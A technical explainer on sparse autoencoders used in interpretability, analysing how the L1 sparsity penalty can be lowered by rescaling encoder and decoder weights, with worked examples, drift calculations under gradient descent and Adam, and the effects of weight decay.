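# Scale invariance between encoder and decoder in sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty

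## What does a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty do?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. They use it mainly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by breaking its computation into parts a person can understand. The usual way to keep the sum short has been an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the total size of the autoencoder's hidden activations. However, training can shrink the hidden activations and lengthen the vectors they multiply in the same proportion, which lowers the penalty without changing the output or the number of active units. Researchers prevent this either by fixing the vectors at length 1 or by including their length in the penalty.

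### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. The autoencoder takes one such vector at a time, for one token at one layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

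Each entry of the vector (a neuron) usually responds to more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition. The network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activation vectors, spread over many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any more must overlap with others, and concepts whose directions overlap interfere when they are active together. Superposition is therefore useful only if few concepts are active at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues,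 2023) emphasizes.

If that account is right, we should look for a long list of directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active. No single neuron corresponded to this direction. The neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the direction itself had sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

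### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each term of the sum corresponds to one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent (many papers say "feature"). The vector d_i is the latent's decoder column, and the nonnegative number f_i(x) is its activation on the input x. The offset b_dec is the decoder bias. The decoder computes x̂ from the activations.

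The encoder supplies the activations. Latent i has an encoder row w_i, with as many entries as x, and an encoder bias b_i, a single number:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The dot product w_i·x measures how far x points along the row. The bias sets a threshold, so with b_i = −2 the latent stays off until the dot product exceeds 2. ReLU outputs exactly zero below the threshold, so an inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction.

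There are usually many more latents than entries in x. On a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors. Training adjusts all the rows, columns and biases to make the following quantity small on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty. "L1" means a sum of absolute values, which here is just the sum of the f_i because activations are never negative. The coefficient λ sets the tradeoff between lower reconstruction error and smaller activations.

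Without the L1 penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct x perfectly without learning anything useful. It could use two latents for each entry of x, one that copies the entry when it is positive and one that copies its absolute value when it is negative, since x_j = ReLU(x_j) − ReLU(−x_j). The decoder columns would then just be the original neuron directions and their negatives. About half the latents would be active on every input, and the L1 penalty increases the loss for these activations.

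Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the activations, so for a vector of 512 entries, the same λ gives the penalty 512 times as much weight relative to the error as it does in the formula above.

Many implementations also subtract the decoder bias from the input before encoding, so that the encoder computes ReLU(w_i·(x − b_dec) + b_i). The decoder adds b_dec back, so the latents need only describe how x differs from it. Bricken and colleagues introduced this step after their autoencoders failed on toy problems that had an offset, and they initialize b_dec to the geometric median of the data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept it in their baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, while Cunningham and colleagues used no decoder bias. The subtraction changes the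 course of training but not what the autoencoder can compute, because w_i·(x − b_dec) + b_i equals w_i·x + (b_i − w_i·b_dec), which is the plain encoder with a different bias. The plain form is therefore enough for everything that follows.

### L1 for training, L0 for reporting

Researchers want few latents to be active on each input, because a person trying to understand an activation vector has to look at every active latent. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. L0 doesn't depend on how large the activations are, so a latent with activation 0.1 counts as much as one with activation 10.

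L0, the number of active latents, is a poor training target because a tiny change in a weight nearly always leaves it unchanged. Its gradient, which the training procedure uses to decide which way to move each weight, is therefore zero almost everywhere. Searching directly for the sparsest combination is not practical either. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, notes that exact L0 minimisation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in general, and that the L1 norm is its classical substitute. The L1 penalty has a usable gradient. It pushes every active latent towards zero with the same force λ, whatever the latent's size, and switches off any latent that improves the reconstruction too little to offset that push.

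The usual practice is to train on L1 and report L0 alongside the reconstruction error. In a toy experiment, Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on eight-entry activation vectors from a small synthetic model. Raising λ from 0.003 to 0.1 lowered L0 from 14.7 to 4.4 and raised the reconstruction error from 0.003 to 0.014. A lower L0 is not always better. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder blends features that tend to occur together when its L0 is too low, and also mixes features when its L0 is too high. They think most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

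The L1 penalty is still in use, and *Follow the Features* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for language models, describes it as the standard way to enforce sparsity. Its weaknesses all come from the difference between what it measures and what L0 measures. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two in *Jumping Ahead*. The penalty pushes down the magnitude of active latents, which makes the reconstruction worse. Rescaling the autoencoder's weights can also change the penalty without changing the reconstruction or L0, and this loophole lets training lower the penalty without making the latents sparser.

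### Adam

Most researchers minimise the loss with the Adam optimiser (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradients were all a hundred times larger, the first average and the square root would both be a hundred times larger too, and the step would stay the same. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate or less per step, however steep the loss is.

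### Rescaling a latent

ReLU has a property on which the loophole depends. For any positive number c,

ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c

For any positive number c, ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c. If z is positive, both sides equal z/c. If z is zero or negative, so is z/c, and both sides are zero. The equation can fail when c is negative: with z = 2 and c = −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2. Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity, and many other activation functions lack it. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that older neural networks often used, outputs 1/2 at z = 0. Dividing that input by 2 leaves it at 0, so the output stays at 1/2 instead of falling to 1/4.

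Dividing a latent's encoder row w_i and bias b_i by a positive constant c divides its activation by c on every input, so the latent still activates on exactly the same inputs. Both the row and the bias have to change. Suppose w_i·x = 6 and b_i = −2, so the activation is 4. Halving both gives 3 − 1 = 2. Halving only the row gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the latent no longer activates on some inputs that used to activate it.

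### Shrinkage

The charge on magnitudes has a consequence that shows up even in the smallest possible autoencoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a single latent. Let the input always be the number 1, let the decoder column have length 1, and set λ = 1. The reconstruction is then simply the activation f, and the loss is

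(1 − f)² + f

The derivative of the loss, 2f − 1, is zero at f = 1/2, where the loss is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. The loss is 1 both at f = 1, which gives perfect reconstruction, and when the latent is off. Training therefore settles on an output of 1/2 instead of the correct value, 1. This doesn't increase sparsity, since one latent is active whether the output is 1/2 or 1.

This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. The same calculation with an input of size g and a general λ gives f = g − λ/2, or zero if g is smaller than λ/2. The shortfall is λ/2 for every input above that threshold, so weaker activations lose a larger fraction of their size. With λ = 1, an input of 10 gives 9.5, an input of 1 gives 0.5, and an input of 0.4 gives 0.

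A real autoencoder has thousands of latents whose correct activations are unknown, so researchers look for shrinkage indirectly. Gao and colleagues froze a trained autoencoder's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searched for the activation sizes that gave the best reconstruction. The sizes tended to rise in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders, which have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Bal repeated the test on his toy model and measured an average rise of 22.5% under L1 and practically none under TopK. The reconstruction error fell sharply in both cases, by 91% under L1 and 65% under TopK, so a lower error is weak evidence of shrinkage, and the rise in activations is the better sign of the penalty's effect.

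Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that scaling the activations back up after training is not enough in practice to repair the damage. They suggest one reason is that the penalty can also leave the encoder and decoder directions worse than they need to be.

Shrinkage and the rescaling loophole are easy to confuse because both make activations smaller. But shrinkage makes the reconstruction worse, while rescaling leaves it unchanged. In the one-latent example, the decoder column had length 1 throughout, so rescaling could not have caused the latent to come out at half its proper size. Fixing one problem therefore need not fix the other. The L1 autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used as their baseline already had decoder columns of exactly unit length, but still had shrinkage that the researchers needed to fix.

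## Why can the L1 cost shrink towards zero while the output stays the same?

The reconstruction depends on each activation multiplied by its decoder column, whereas the L1 penalty depends only on the activation. A latent with activation 4 and a decoder column of length 1 adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction. With activation 0.04 and a column of length 100 pointing the same way, it adds the same vector, but its penalty falls from 4λ to 0.04λ. Training can reach this lower penalty because the encoder can produce activations of any size.

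### The rescaling symmetry

Choose a positive number c_i for each latent, and change the latent's weights as follows:

w_i → w_i/c_i, b_i → b_i/c_i, d_i → c_i d_i

The decoder bias b_dec stays as it is. By the homogeneity of ReLU, the latent's new activation on any input x is

f_i′(x) = ReLU((w_i·x + b_i)/c_i) = f_i(x)/c_i

The latent adds its new activation times its new column to the reconstruction:

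f_i′(x) d_i′ = (f_i(x)/c_i)(c_i d_i) = f_i(x) d_i

The factors cancel, so every term of the sum is unchanged. Since b_dec is also unchanged, the autoencoder gives the same x̂ on every input. L0 stays the same too, because f_i(x)/c_i is positive exactly when f_i(x) is.

Dividing latent i's activation by c_i and multiplying its decoder column by c_i leaves the output unchanged, but the L1 penalty goes from λ Σ f_i(x) to λ Σ f_i(x)/c_i. Latent i's term shrinks if c_i is above 1 and grows if c_i is below 1, so minimizing the loss pushes towards small activations and long decoder columns.

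We can choose each latent's factor c_i independently. In the largest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained, that gives 131,072 numbers we could change without affecting the output. Each latent has only one such number because c_i determines the changes to the row, the bias and the column. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, train sparse autoencoders on networks that solve differential equations. They describe a "three-way degeneracy" in which the encoder weights, the decoder columns and the activations share the scale, but for each latent these three quantities have a single degree of freedom between them.

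The size of an activation is therefore meaningful only relative to the length of its decoder column. An activation of 5 in one autoencoder may contribute less to the output than an activation of 0.5 in another. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends that researchers who compare autoencoders record how each one normalises its decoder.

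Most papers state the symmetry in a sentence or two, as the reason for a fix. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude from it, in their paper on gated autoencoders, that the column lengths need a constraint. Their *Jumping Ahead* says that the L1 penalty is not invariant under reparameterisation, meaning that it gives different values to two sets of weights that compute the same thing. Gao and colleagues write that without a fix the L1 loss "can be gamed", and *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that the penalty can become arbitrarily small. These passages rely on algebra, which is enough to show that the loophole exists, and none of them describes a training run in which it happened.

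### The loss has no minimum

Let R be the average reconstruction error and P the average sum of the activations, so that the loss is R + λP. If we multiply every decoder column by the same factor c and rescale the encoder so that every activation is divided by c, the reconstruction stays the same and the loss becomes R + λP/c. Suppose that R = 10 and λP = 20. The loss is then 30 at c = 1, 10.2 at c = 100 and 10.002 at c = 10,000. As c grows, it approaches 10 but never reaches it.

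For every value of λ, the infimum of R + λP over all possible weights equals the infimum of R alone. The infimum of a quantity is the largest number that it never falls below, and the quantity may approach this number without reaching it.

Since λP is never negative, the infimum of R + λP is at least the infimum of R. To show that the two are equal, we can choose weights whose reconstruction error is within ε of the infimum of R, for any ε > 0, then rescale the encoder and decoder until λP/c is also smaller than ε. Rescaling leaves R unchanged, so the loss is now within 2ε of the infimum of R, and we can make ε as small as we like.

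No finite weights achieve this best loss on realistic data. The penalty would have to be exactly zero, so every latent would be off on every input and the autoencoder would always output the constant b_dec. Language model activations vary far too much for a constant to reconstruct them as well as the best set of latents could.

If latent i is active on at least some of the data, raising c_i slightly above 1 leaves R the same and lowers the loss at the rate λE[f_i(x)]. Weights with such a latent therefore cannot be even a local minimum. Raising c_i further keeps lowering the loss towards the degenerate solution, a limit in which the activations go to zero and the decoder columns grow without bound. This does not determine how quickly an optimiser would move in that direction.

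The useless autoencoder from the previous section copies each entry of x with a pair of latents, so it needs 1,024 latents for a vector of 512 entries. If we divide its encoder rows by c and multiply its decoder columns by c, it still reconstructs x perfectly, with about half of its latents active on every input, but its penalty becomes λ Σ |x_j|/c. We can bring its loss as close to zero as we like by increasing c, so the L1 penalty no longer rules this solution out.

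The coefficient λ also sets the tradeoff between error and sparsity only if something else sets the length of the decoder columns. Otherwise, the infimum of the loss is the same for λ = 0.001 and λ = 1,000. Multiplying every column by c and dividing every latent by c has the same effect on the loss as replacing λ with λ/c, so a researcher who raises λ tenfold to get a sparser autoencoder gets no extra sparsity if the columns also grow tenfold.

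### The one-latent example with a longer column

The one-latent example that illustrated shrinkage had a column of length 1. Now let the column have length D. The input is still always 1, the output is Df, and the loss is

(1 − Df)² + λf

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives −2D(1 − Df) + λ = 0, and therefore

f = 1/D − λ/(2D²)

The output Df is 1 − λ/(2D), which leaves a squared error of λ²/(4D²). Adding the penalty λf = λ/D − λ²/(2D²) gives the best loss for a column of length D:

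λ/D − λ²/(4D²)

The formula holds if D is greater than λ/2, since otherwise the latent stays off. For λ = 1 it gives these values:

| Column length D | Activation f | Output Df | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.995 | 0.00998 |

The drop in loss from 0.75 to 0.0975 has two parts. First, rescaling the D = 1 solution by a factor of 10 reduces the activation to 0.05 and leaves the output at 0.5. The squared error stays at 0.25 while the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the loss is 0.30. Second, each unit of activation now adds ten times as much to the output for the same penalty, so raising the activation from 0.05 to 0.095 reduces the error almost to zero and lowers the loss to 0.0975.

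The output also gets closer to the correct value of 1 as the column grows, so shrinkage fades. This is an improvement for one latent with a constant input, but the penalty no longer switches off weak latents. If the input is g instead of 1, the same calculation shows that the latent turns on only when g exceeds λ/(2D). With λ = 1 and D = 1, it stays off for every input below 0.5. With D = 100, it stays off only for inputs below 0.005, so it responds to small fluctuations that the penalty should have filtered out.

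### How the autoencoder becomes less sparse

Rescaling on its own leaves L0 unchanged, so it may seem harmless. The harm comes from what the loss favours afterwards. Consider the two-dimensional input x = (1, 1) and three decoder columns:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1), d_3 = (1, 1)/√2

The decoder vectors d_1, d_2 and d_3 all have length 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct x perfectly with d_3 alone, at an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, or with d_1 and d_2 together, at an activation of 1 each. The L1 costs are 1.41λ and 2λ, so the penalty is lower for the sparser code, which has one active latent.

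If d_1 and d_2 are made ten times longer, they need activations of only 0.1 each. The two-latent code then has an L1 penalty of 0.2λ, while the one-latent code's penalty is still 1.41λ, so the less sparse code now has the lower penalty. This is true whenever d_1 and d_2 are more than √2 times as long as d_3.

This reversal happened because the columns grew by different factors. If all three grow tenfold, the L1 penalty for reconstructing (1, 1) is 0.141λ with the one-latent code and 0.2λ with the two-latent code, so the one-latent code still has the lower penalty. Equal growth also makes the autoencoder less sparse, but it does so by weakening the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

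For example, take the input (1, 1.1) with λ = 1. The closest reconstruction using d_3 alone is (1.05, 1.05), with an activation of 1.485 and a squared error of 0.005. Lowering the activation of d_3 to 1.414 and adding d_2 with an activation of 0.1 makes the reconstruction perfect but raises the sum of the activations by 0.029. With unit-length columns, this increase in the penalty is larger than the 0.005 reduction in error, so the one-latent code has the lower loss. With columns ten times longer, the activations are ten times smaller, so the penalty increases by only 0.0029 and the two-latent code has the lower loss. If we instead choose the activations that minimize the full loss, including the effect of shrinkage, one latent is still active with unit-length columns and two with the longer columns. An autoencoder with many latents has similar trade-offs on every input, and longer columns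 favor using more latents.

### Other penalties and deeper decoders

Other sparsity penalties have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider a decoder that multiplies the vector of activations z by a matrix W. The z that reconstructs an input best will usually have few entries near zero. Multiplying z by a small positive number α and dividing W by α brings every entry of z as close to zero as we like and leaves Wz unchanged. Lu and colleagues conclude that rescaling can push any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero arbitrarily close to that minimum. The L1 penalty isn't smooth at zero, but the argument still applies because it only requires the penalty to approach its minimum continuously as the activations approach zero.

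One example is the penalty Σ log(|z_j| + ε), where ε is a small constant. Researchers use it because it approximates a count of the active latents better than L1 does. With ε = 0.01, a latent with activation 1 contributes about 0.01 to the penalty, and an inactive latent contributes −4.61. A rescaling that reduces the activation to 0.001 lowers the contribution to −4.51. The latent is still active and has the same effect on the output, but its penalty is now close to that of an inactive latent.

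A penalty that sums the activations raised to a power p between 0 and 1 approximates the number of active latents (L0) more closely than L1 does. Rescaling by c reduces this penalty by a factor of c^p instead of c. For c = 100, the penalty falls by a factor of 10 if p = 0.5 and by a factor of about 1.6 if p = 0.1. Brzozowski and Chung test their method together with p-annealing, which lowers p towards zero during training. Rescaling therefore reduces the penalty less as training proceeds, but it still has some effect as long as p is above zero. Rescaling doesn't change L0 (p = 0), because L0 depends only on whether each activation is positive. TopK autoencoders also avoid the problem, since they limit the number of active latents directly.

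According to Lu and colleagues, the scale ambiguity generally remains if we stack more nonlinear layers on top of the decoder, unless something restricts the decoder's weights. Such a decoder usually begins by multiplying z by a matrix, so if we multiply z by α and divide that matrix by α, the later layers receive the same input as before. An exception would be a decoder that applied a fixed sigmoid directly to z, because it would have no weights before the sigmoid that we could divide by α.

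The problem was known before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models. *Construction of Latent Descriptor Space and Inference Model of Hand-Object Interactions* (2017) avoids a plain L1 term because scaling down the encoder's output can make that term arbitrarily small. It instead uses the L1 norm of the activations divided by their Euclidean length, a ratio that stays the same when all the activations shrink by the same factor.

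Penalizing the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm would still let these autoencoders lower the penalty without changing the output, because each latent has its own scaling factor. Suppose two latents each have activation 1, so the ratio is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Rescaling one of them by c = 100 changes the activations to 1 and 0.01, and the ratio falls to about 1.01, near its minimum of 1. Both latents are still active and the reconstruction is the same. A scale-free penalty for these autoencoders must not change when each latent is rescaled separately.

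### What breaks the symmetry

The proof requires c_i to be positive because the homogeneity of ReLU fails for negative factors. This restriction doesn't stop the L1 penalty from shrinking towards zero, because that only requires factors greater than 1.

Tied weights break the scale symmetry. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector as the encoder row and the decoder column of each latent, partly to halve memory use and partly to avoid deciding which of the two represents the feature. Rescaling would divide the row by c_i and multiply the column by c_i, so the two stay equal only if c_i = 1.

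Even so, Cunningham and colleagues normalised the vectors to length 1, to stop the model from lowering the L1 term by making them longer. The one-latent example shows how a tied autoencoder could do this. Suppose the input is 1, the row and the column both equal 10, and the bias is −9.9. The activation is then 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the output is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the reconstruction is perfect and the L1 cost is a tenth of what it would be with weights of 1 and no bias. This only works if the input is always the same. An input of 1.1 gives an activation of 1.1 and an output of 11, and an input of 0.9 gives 0. Tied weights therefore prevent the model from rescaling the weights without changing the output, but a latent can still lower its L1 cost in this way if its activation hardly varies when it is on.

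Subtracting the decoder bias b_dec from the input before encoding doesn't break the symmetry, because dividing w_i and b_i by c_i divides everything inside the ReLU by c_i. The decoder bias itself needs no rescaling, so the latents can have different factors even though they all share this bias.

A constraint that links the encoder and the decoder does not necessarily fix the scale. Brzozowski and Chung require the dot product w_i·d_i to equal 1 for every latent, because they found that latents with a dot product near zero tend to be hard to interpret. But the dot product is the same before and after rescaling:

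(w_i/c_i)·(c_i d_i) = w_i·d_i

The constraint makes a latent's encoder row agree with its decoder column but leaves the column's length free, so if a latent satisfies the constraint, every rescaled version of it does too. Brzozowski and Chung therefore still need a penalty that takes the length into account.

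## How far would training actually drift, and would weight decay stop it?

The rescaling symmetry lets a plain L1 autoencoder lower its loss by lengthening its decoder columns. Gradient descent does this slowly, and more slowly as the columns grow, while Adam can do it much faster. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, stops the growth but turns the L1 penalty into a different penalty.

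### The drift equation

Each step of gradient descent changes each weight by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a smooth path and the time t equals η times the number of steps. The equation below and the growth rates that follow from it are original calculations, not published results. They assume free decoder columns, gradients averaged over all the data, and a loss consisting only of the average reconstruction error R and the L1 penalty.

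Dividing w_i and b_i by c_i and multiplying d_i by c_i leaves R unchanged, so the derivative of R with respect to c_i is zero. At c_i = 1 this gives

d_i·∂R/∂d_i = w_i·∂R/∂w_i + b_i ∂R/∂b_i

The latent's penalty λE[f_i] does not depend on d_i, and it doubles when w_i and b_i both double. It is therefore proportional to their common scale, which means that

w_i·∂(λE[f_i])/∂w_i + b_i ∂(λE[f_i])/∂b_i = λE[f_i]

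Under gradient flow, the squared length of a vector of weights changes at −2 times the dot product of the vector with its gradient. For the column and the encoder this gives

d/dt ‖d_i‖² = −2 d_i·∂R/∂d_i

d/dt (‖w_i‖² + b_i²) = −2(w_i·∂R/∂w_i + b_i ∂R/∂b_i) − 2λE[f_i]

By the first equation, the terms containing R are equal. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

d/dt (‖d_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² − b_i²) = 2λE[f_i]

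Without the L1 penalty the right side is zero, so the column cannot grow unless the encoder weights grow too. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this conservation law for every hidden neuron of a ReLU network. It also checks the law with finite steps on a three-layer network whose layers started at about the same size. After 10,000 steps, their squared sizes all lay between 42 and 44. With the L1 penalty, the difference between column and encoder rises as long as the latent activates on any data.

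### Growth under gradient descent

The penalty does not contain d_i, so it lengthens the column only indirectly, through shrinkage. In the one-latent example with input 1 and λ = 1, the best activation f for a column of length D leaves the output too small by 1/(2D). Gradient descent reduces this error by lengthening the column, at a rate of 2 · 1/(2D) · f = f/D. This rate is 0.5 at D = 1, 0.0095 at D = 10 and about 0.0001 at D = 100. It falls because both the error and the activation get smaller as the column grows.

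The same law holds for a latent in a larger autoencoder if its average contribution A = E[f_i]‖d_i‖ stays fixed while its scale changes. This is reasonable once the reconstruction has settled, although A rises a little as shrinkage fades. Write D for ‖d_i‖, so that E[f_i] = A/D. The encoder weights shrink as the column grows, and their squares soon become negligible beside D². The drift equation then becomes d(D²)/dt = 2λA/D, or dD/dt = λA/D². Starting from length D₀, the solution is

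D³ = D₀³ + 3λAt

For large t, the column length is therefore about (3λAt)^(1/3). Suppose λA = 1, the column starts at length 1 and the learning rate is 0.0001. After 100,000 steps the column has length 3.1. It reaches 10 after 3.3 million steps and 100 after 3.3 billion. The 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would last about 2 million steps in batches of 4,096, and the column would grow to length 8.4.

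The L1 penalty therefore weakens during training but does not vanish. Its strength relative to the reconstruction error is λ/D, which grows as λ^(2/3) at fixed t, so multiplying λ by 10 increases this relative strength by a factor of only about 4.6. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, noted a related problem for autoencoders with tied weights. If the weights have no fixed length, changing the coefficient also changes their lengths, and the effect on a latent's input to its activation function is "largely unpredictable".

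The columns also grow by different amounts, in proportion to A^(1/3), so latents that contribute more on average get longer columns. In the earlier example with the input (1, 1), the less sparse code had the lower L1 penalty once the first two columns were more than √2 times as long as the third. Under the growth law, this happens when the first two latents each have an average contribution more than 2.8 times that of the third.

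### Noise and Adam

Training estimates each gradient from a random batch, and the noise in these estimates may limit the drift. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that when a loss has a rescaling symmetry between two weights u and w, gradient descent conserves u² − w², while batch noise pulls the weights towards u² = w². *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends this to a wider class of symmetries and finds that the balance point does not depend on the starting weights.

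These theorems apply to losses that rescaling leaves unchanged, but the L1 penalty changes under rescaling. Repeating the algebra above for a finite step on one batch shows that the difference between the squared sizes of the column and the encoder changes by the usual drift plus η²(‖g_d‖² − ‖g_w‖² − g_b²), where g_d, g_w and g_b are the batch gradients for the column, the row and the bias. The encoder's reconstruction gradient contains d_i as a factor, so it grows with D, while the column's gradient contains f_i, so it shrinks. For a long column, the extra term is negative and its magnitude grows roughly as D², while the drift shrinks as 1/D. Plain stochastic gradient descent should therefore stop lengthening the column at some finite length.

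Under gradient descent, a column's growth slows because its gradient shrinks. Adam, which most researchers use, mostly cancels this slowdown. If each entry's gradient keeps the same sign, each entry moves by about η per step, and a column with n entries can lengthen by up to η√n. With 512 entries and a learning rate of 0.0001, that is up to 0.0023 per step, or 226 over 100,000 steps, compared with a total growth of 2.1 under gradient flow.

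That figure is an upper limit. Gradients that change sign from batch to batch partly cancel in Adam's running average of gradients but not in its running average of squared gradients, which makes the steps smaller. An encoder row of length 1 has entries of about 0.044, and dividing them by 226 leaves about 0.0002, only twice the size of an Adam step. Each update could then change the latent's activations substantially, which may also interfere with the drift. The conservation law does not cover Adam, and Du and colleagues left adaptive optimisers to future work.

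### Weight decay

Lu and colleagues prevent the degenerate solution by adding a penalty on the squared decoder weights. Suppose each latent adds μ‖d_i‖² to the loss. Rescaling a latent changes only its L1 term and this new term, which together equal

λA/D + μD²

The first term falls as the column grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives D³ = λA/(2μ), so the column now has a finite best length. Substituting this length back into the sum gives the latent's total cost:

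3(μλ²A²/4)^(1/3)

This result is also an original calculation, and it assumes that the encoder weights are not penalized. It depends on the two coefficients only through the product μλ², so raising μ a hundredfold has the same effect on the trade-off as raising λ tenfold. The resulting penalty is proportional to A^(2/3) instead of A, so it differs from L1 with fixed columns.

For example, when all columns have length 1, one latent with an average contribution of 2 has the same L1 penalty as two latents with contributions of 1 each. With weight decay, the penalty is 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59 units for the single latent and 2 for the pair. Because A is an average over the whole dataset, the penalty favours using fewer latents overall, but not necessarily fewer on each input.

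Weight decay also penalises rare latents more heavily. The penalty on each additional unit of contribution is λ/D, and D is proportional to A^(1/3). If two latents are equally strong when active, but one is active on 13% of tokens and the other on 0.13%, the rarer one has a column 4.6 times shorter and a penalty per unit 4.6 times as large. A dead latent has A = 0, and its column shrinks to zero. Rare, specific latents, such as the one for Arabic script, are often the ones researchers hope to find.

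Training with weight decay can still produce a working autoencoder. Lu and colleagues trained one with 300 latents on about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia model, using λ = 0.32 and μ = 0.2. It used an average of 38.2 latents per input and had a reconstruction error of 46.2, while a TopK autoencoder reached 45.1 with 30 latents per input. If their autoencoder reached its optimum, the formula predicts a column length of 0.93 for a latent with A = 1 and 0.2 for one with A = 0.01.

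Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, with weight decay as the only safeguard. The decoder columns resembled pen strokes at low λ and whole digits at high λ, much like those of autoencoders with unit-length columns. However, as λ increased, the encoders had a larger share of noisy features than the alternatives did.

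### A 2026 study of weight penalties

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights together, mainly to make autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn the same latents. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, and two variants of TopK, on activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Each decoder column started as a copy of its encoder row (tied initialisation) and had length 1 throughout training.

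Across three seeds, the penalty on squared weights raised the share of surviving latents that matched between runs from under 2% to about 35%. It also collapsed about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, the setting the researchers used for steering, 1,699 latents remained.

To steer the model, Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's decoder column, multiplied by 5, to the model's internal state while it generated text. A language model then judged whether the text's relation to the latent's concept had changed. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the weight penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it. The second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because automatic labelling gave no valid explanation for them. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a suitable number of latents,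 but they did not compare against a smaller autoencoder without the penalty.

These language-model experiments do not test whether weight decay stops the drift. They use TopK, which has no L1 penalty that rescaling could reduce. Their decoder columns also have unit length, so the squared decoder weights always sum to the number of latents, and weight decay affects training only through the encoder.

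### Published runs with a free decoder

No published study appears to report both decoder column lengths and L0 for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder trained on language model activations with a plain L1 penalty and unconstrained columns. The clearest related evidence comes from Evtimova and LeCun, who observed collapse, meaning a drift towards the degenerate solution, when they removed both their own safeguard and every restriction on the decoder weights. This happened with linear decoders and with decoders that had a hidden layer.

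This confirms that training can follow the loophole, but their description of the runs gives no column lengths, L0 or time to collapse. Their method also differs from a standard sparse autoencoder in that an iterative search of up to 200 steps finds the activations for each input, and the encoder learns to predict the result. The activations can therefore adjust to a longer decoder column before the encoder weights change.

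Jedryszek and Crook may have come closer to the standard setup in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty. They describe the baseline as having no decoder constraint, although the caption of their results mentions unit-length columns. Only 3.6% of the baseline's latents had a close match in a run with another seed, compared with 48.3% after they introduced tied initialisation and unit-length columns. They made both changes at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of column length. They also report neither column lengths nor L0.

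### Signs of drift

A falling L1 term is not enough to show that an autoencoder is becoming sparser. The calculations above predict different patterns for the two cases:

| Quantity | Drift in scale | Greater sparsity at fixed column length |
|---|---|---|
| L1 term | Falls | Usually falls |
| L0 | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Decoder column lengths | Keep rising | Stay the same |
| Encoder rows and biases | Shrink together | No fixed pattern |
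| Average of Σ f_i‖d_i‖ | Stays level or rises | Usually falls |
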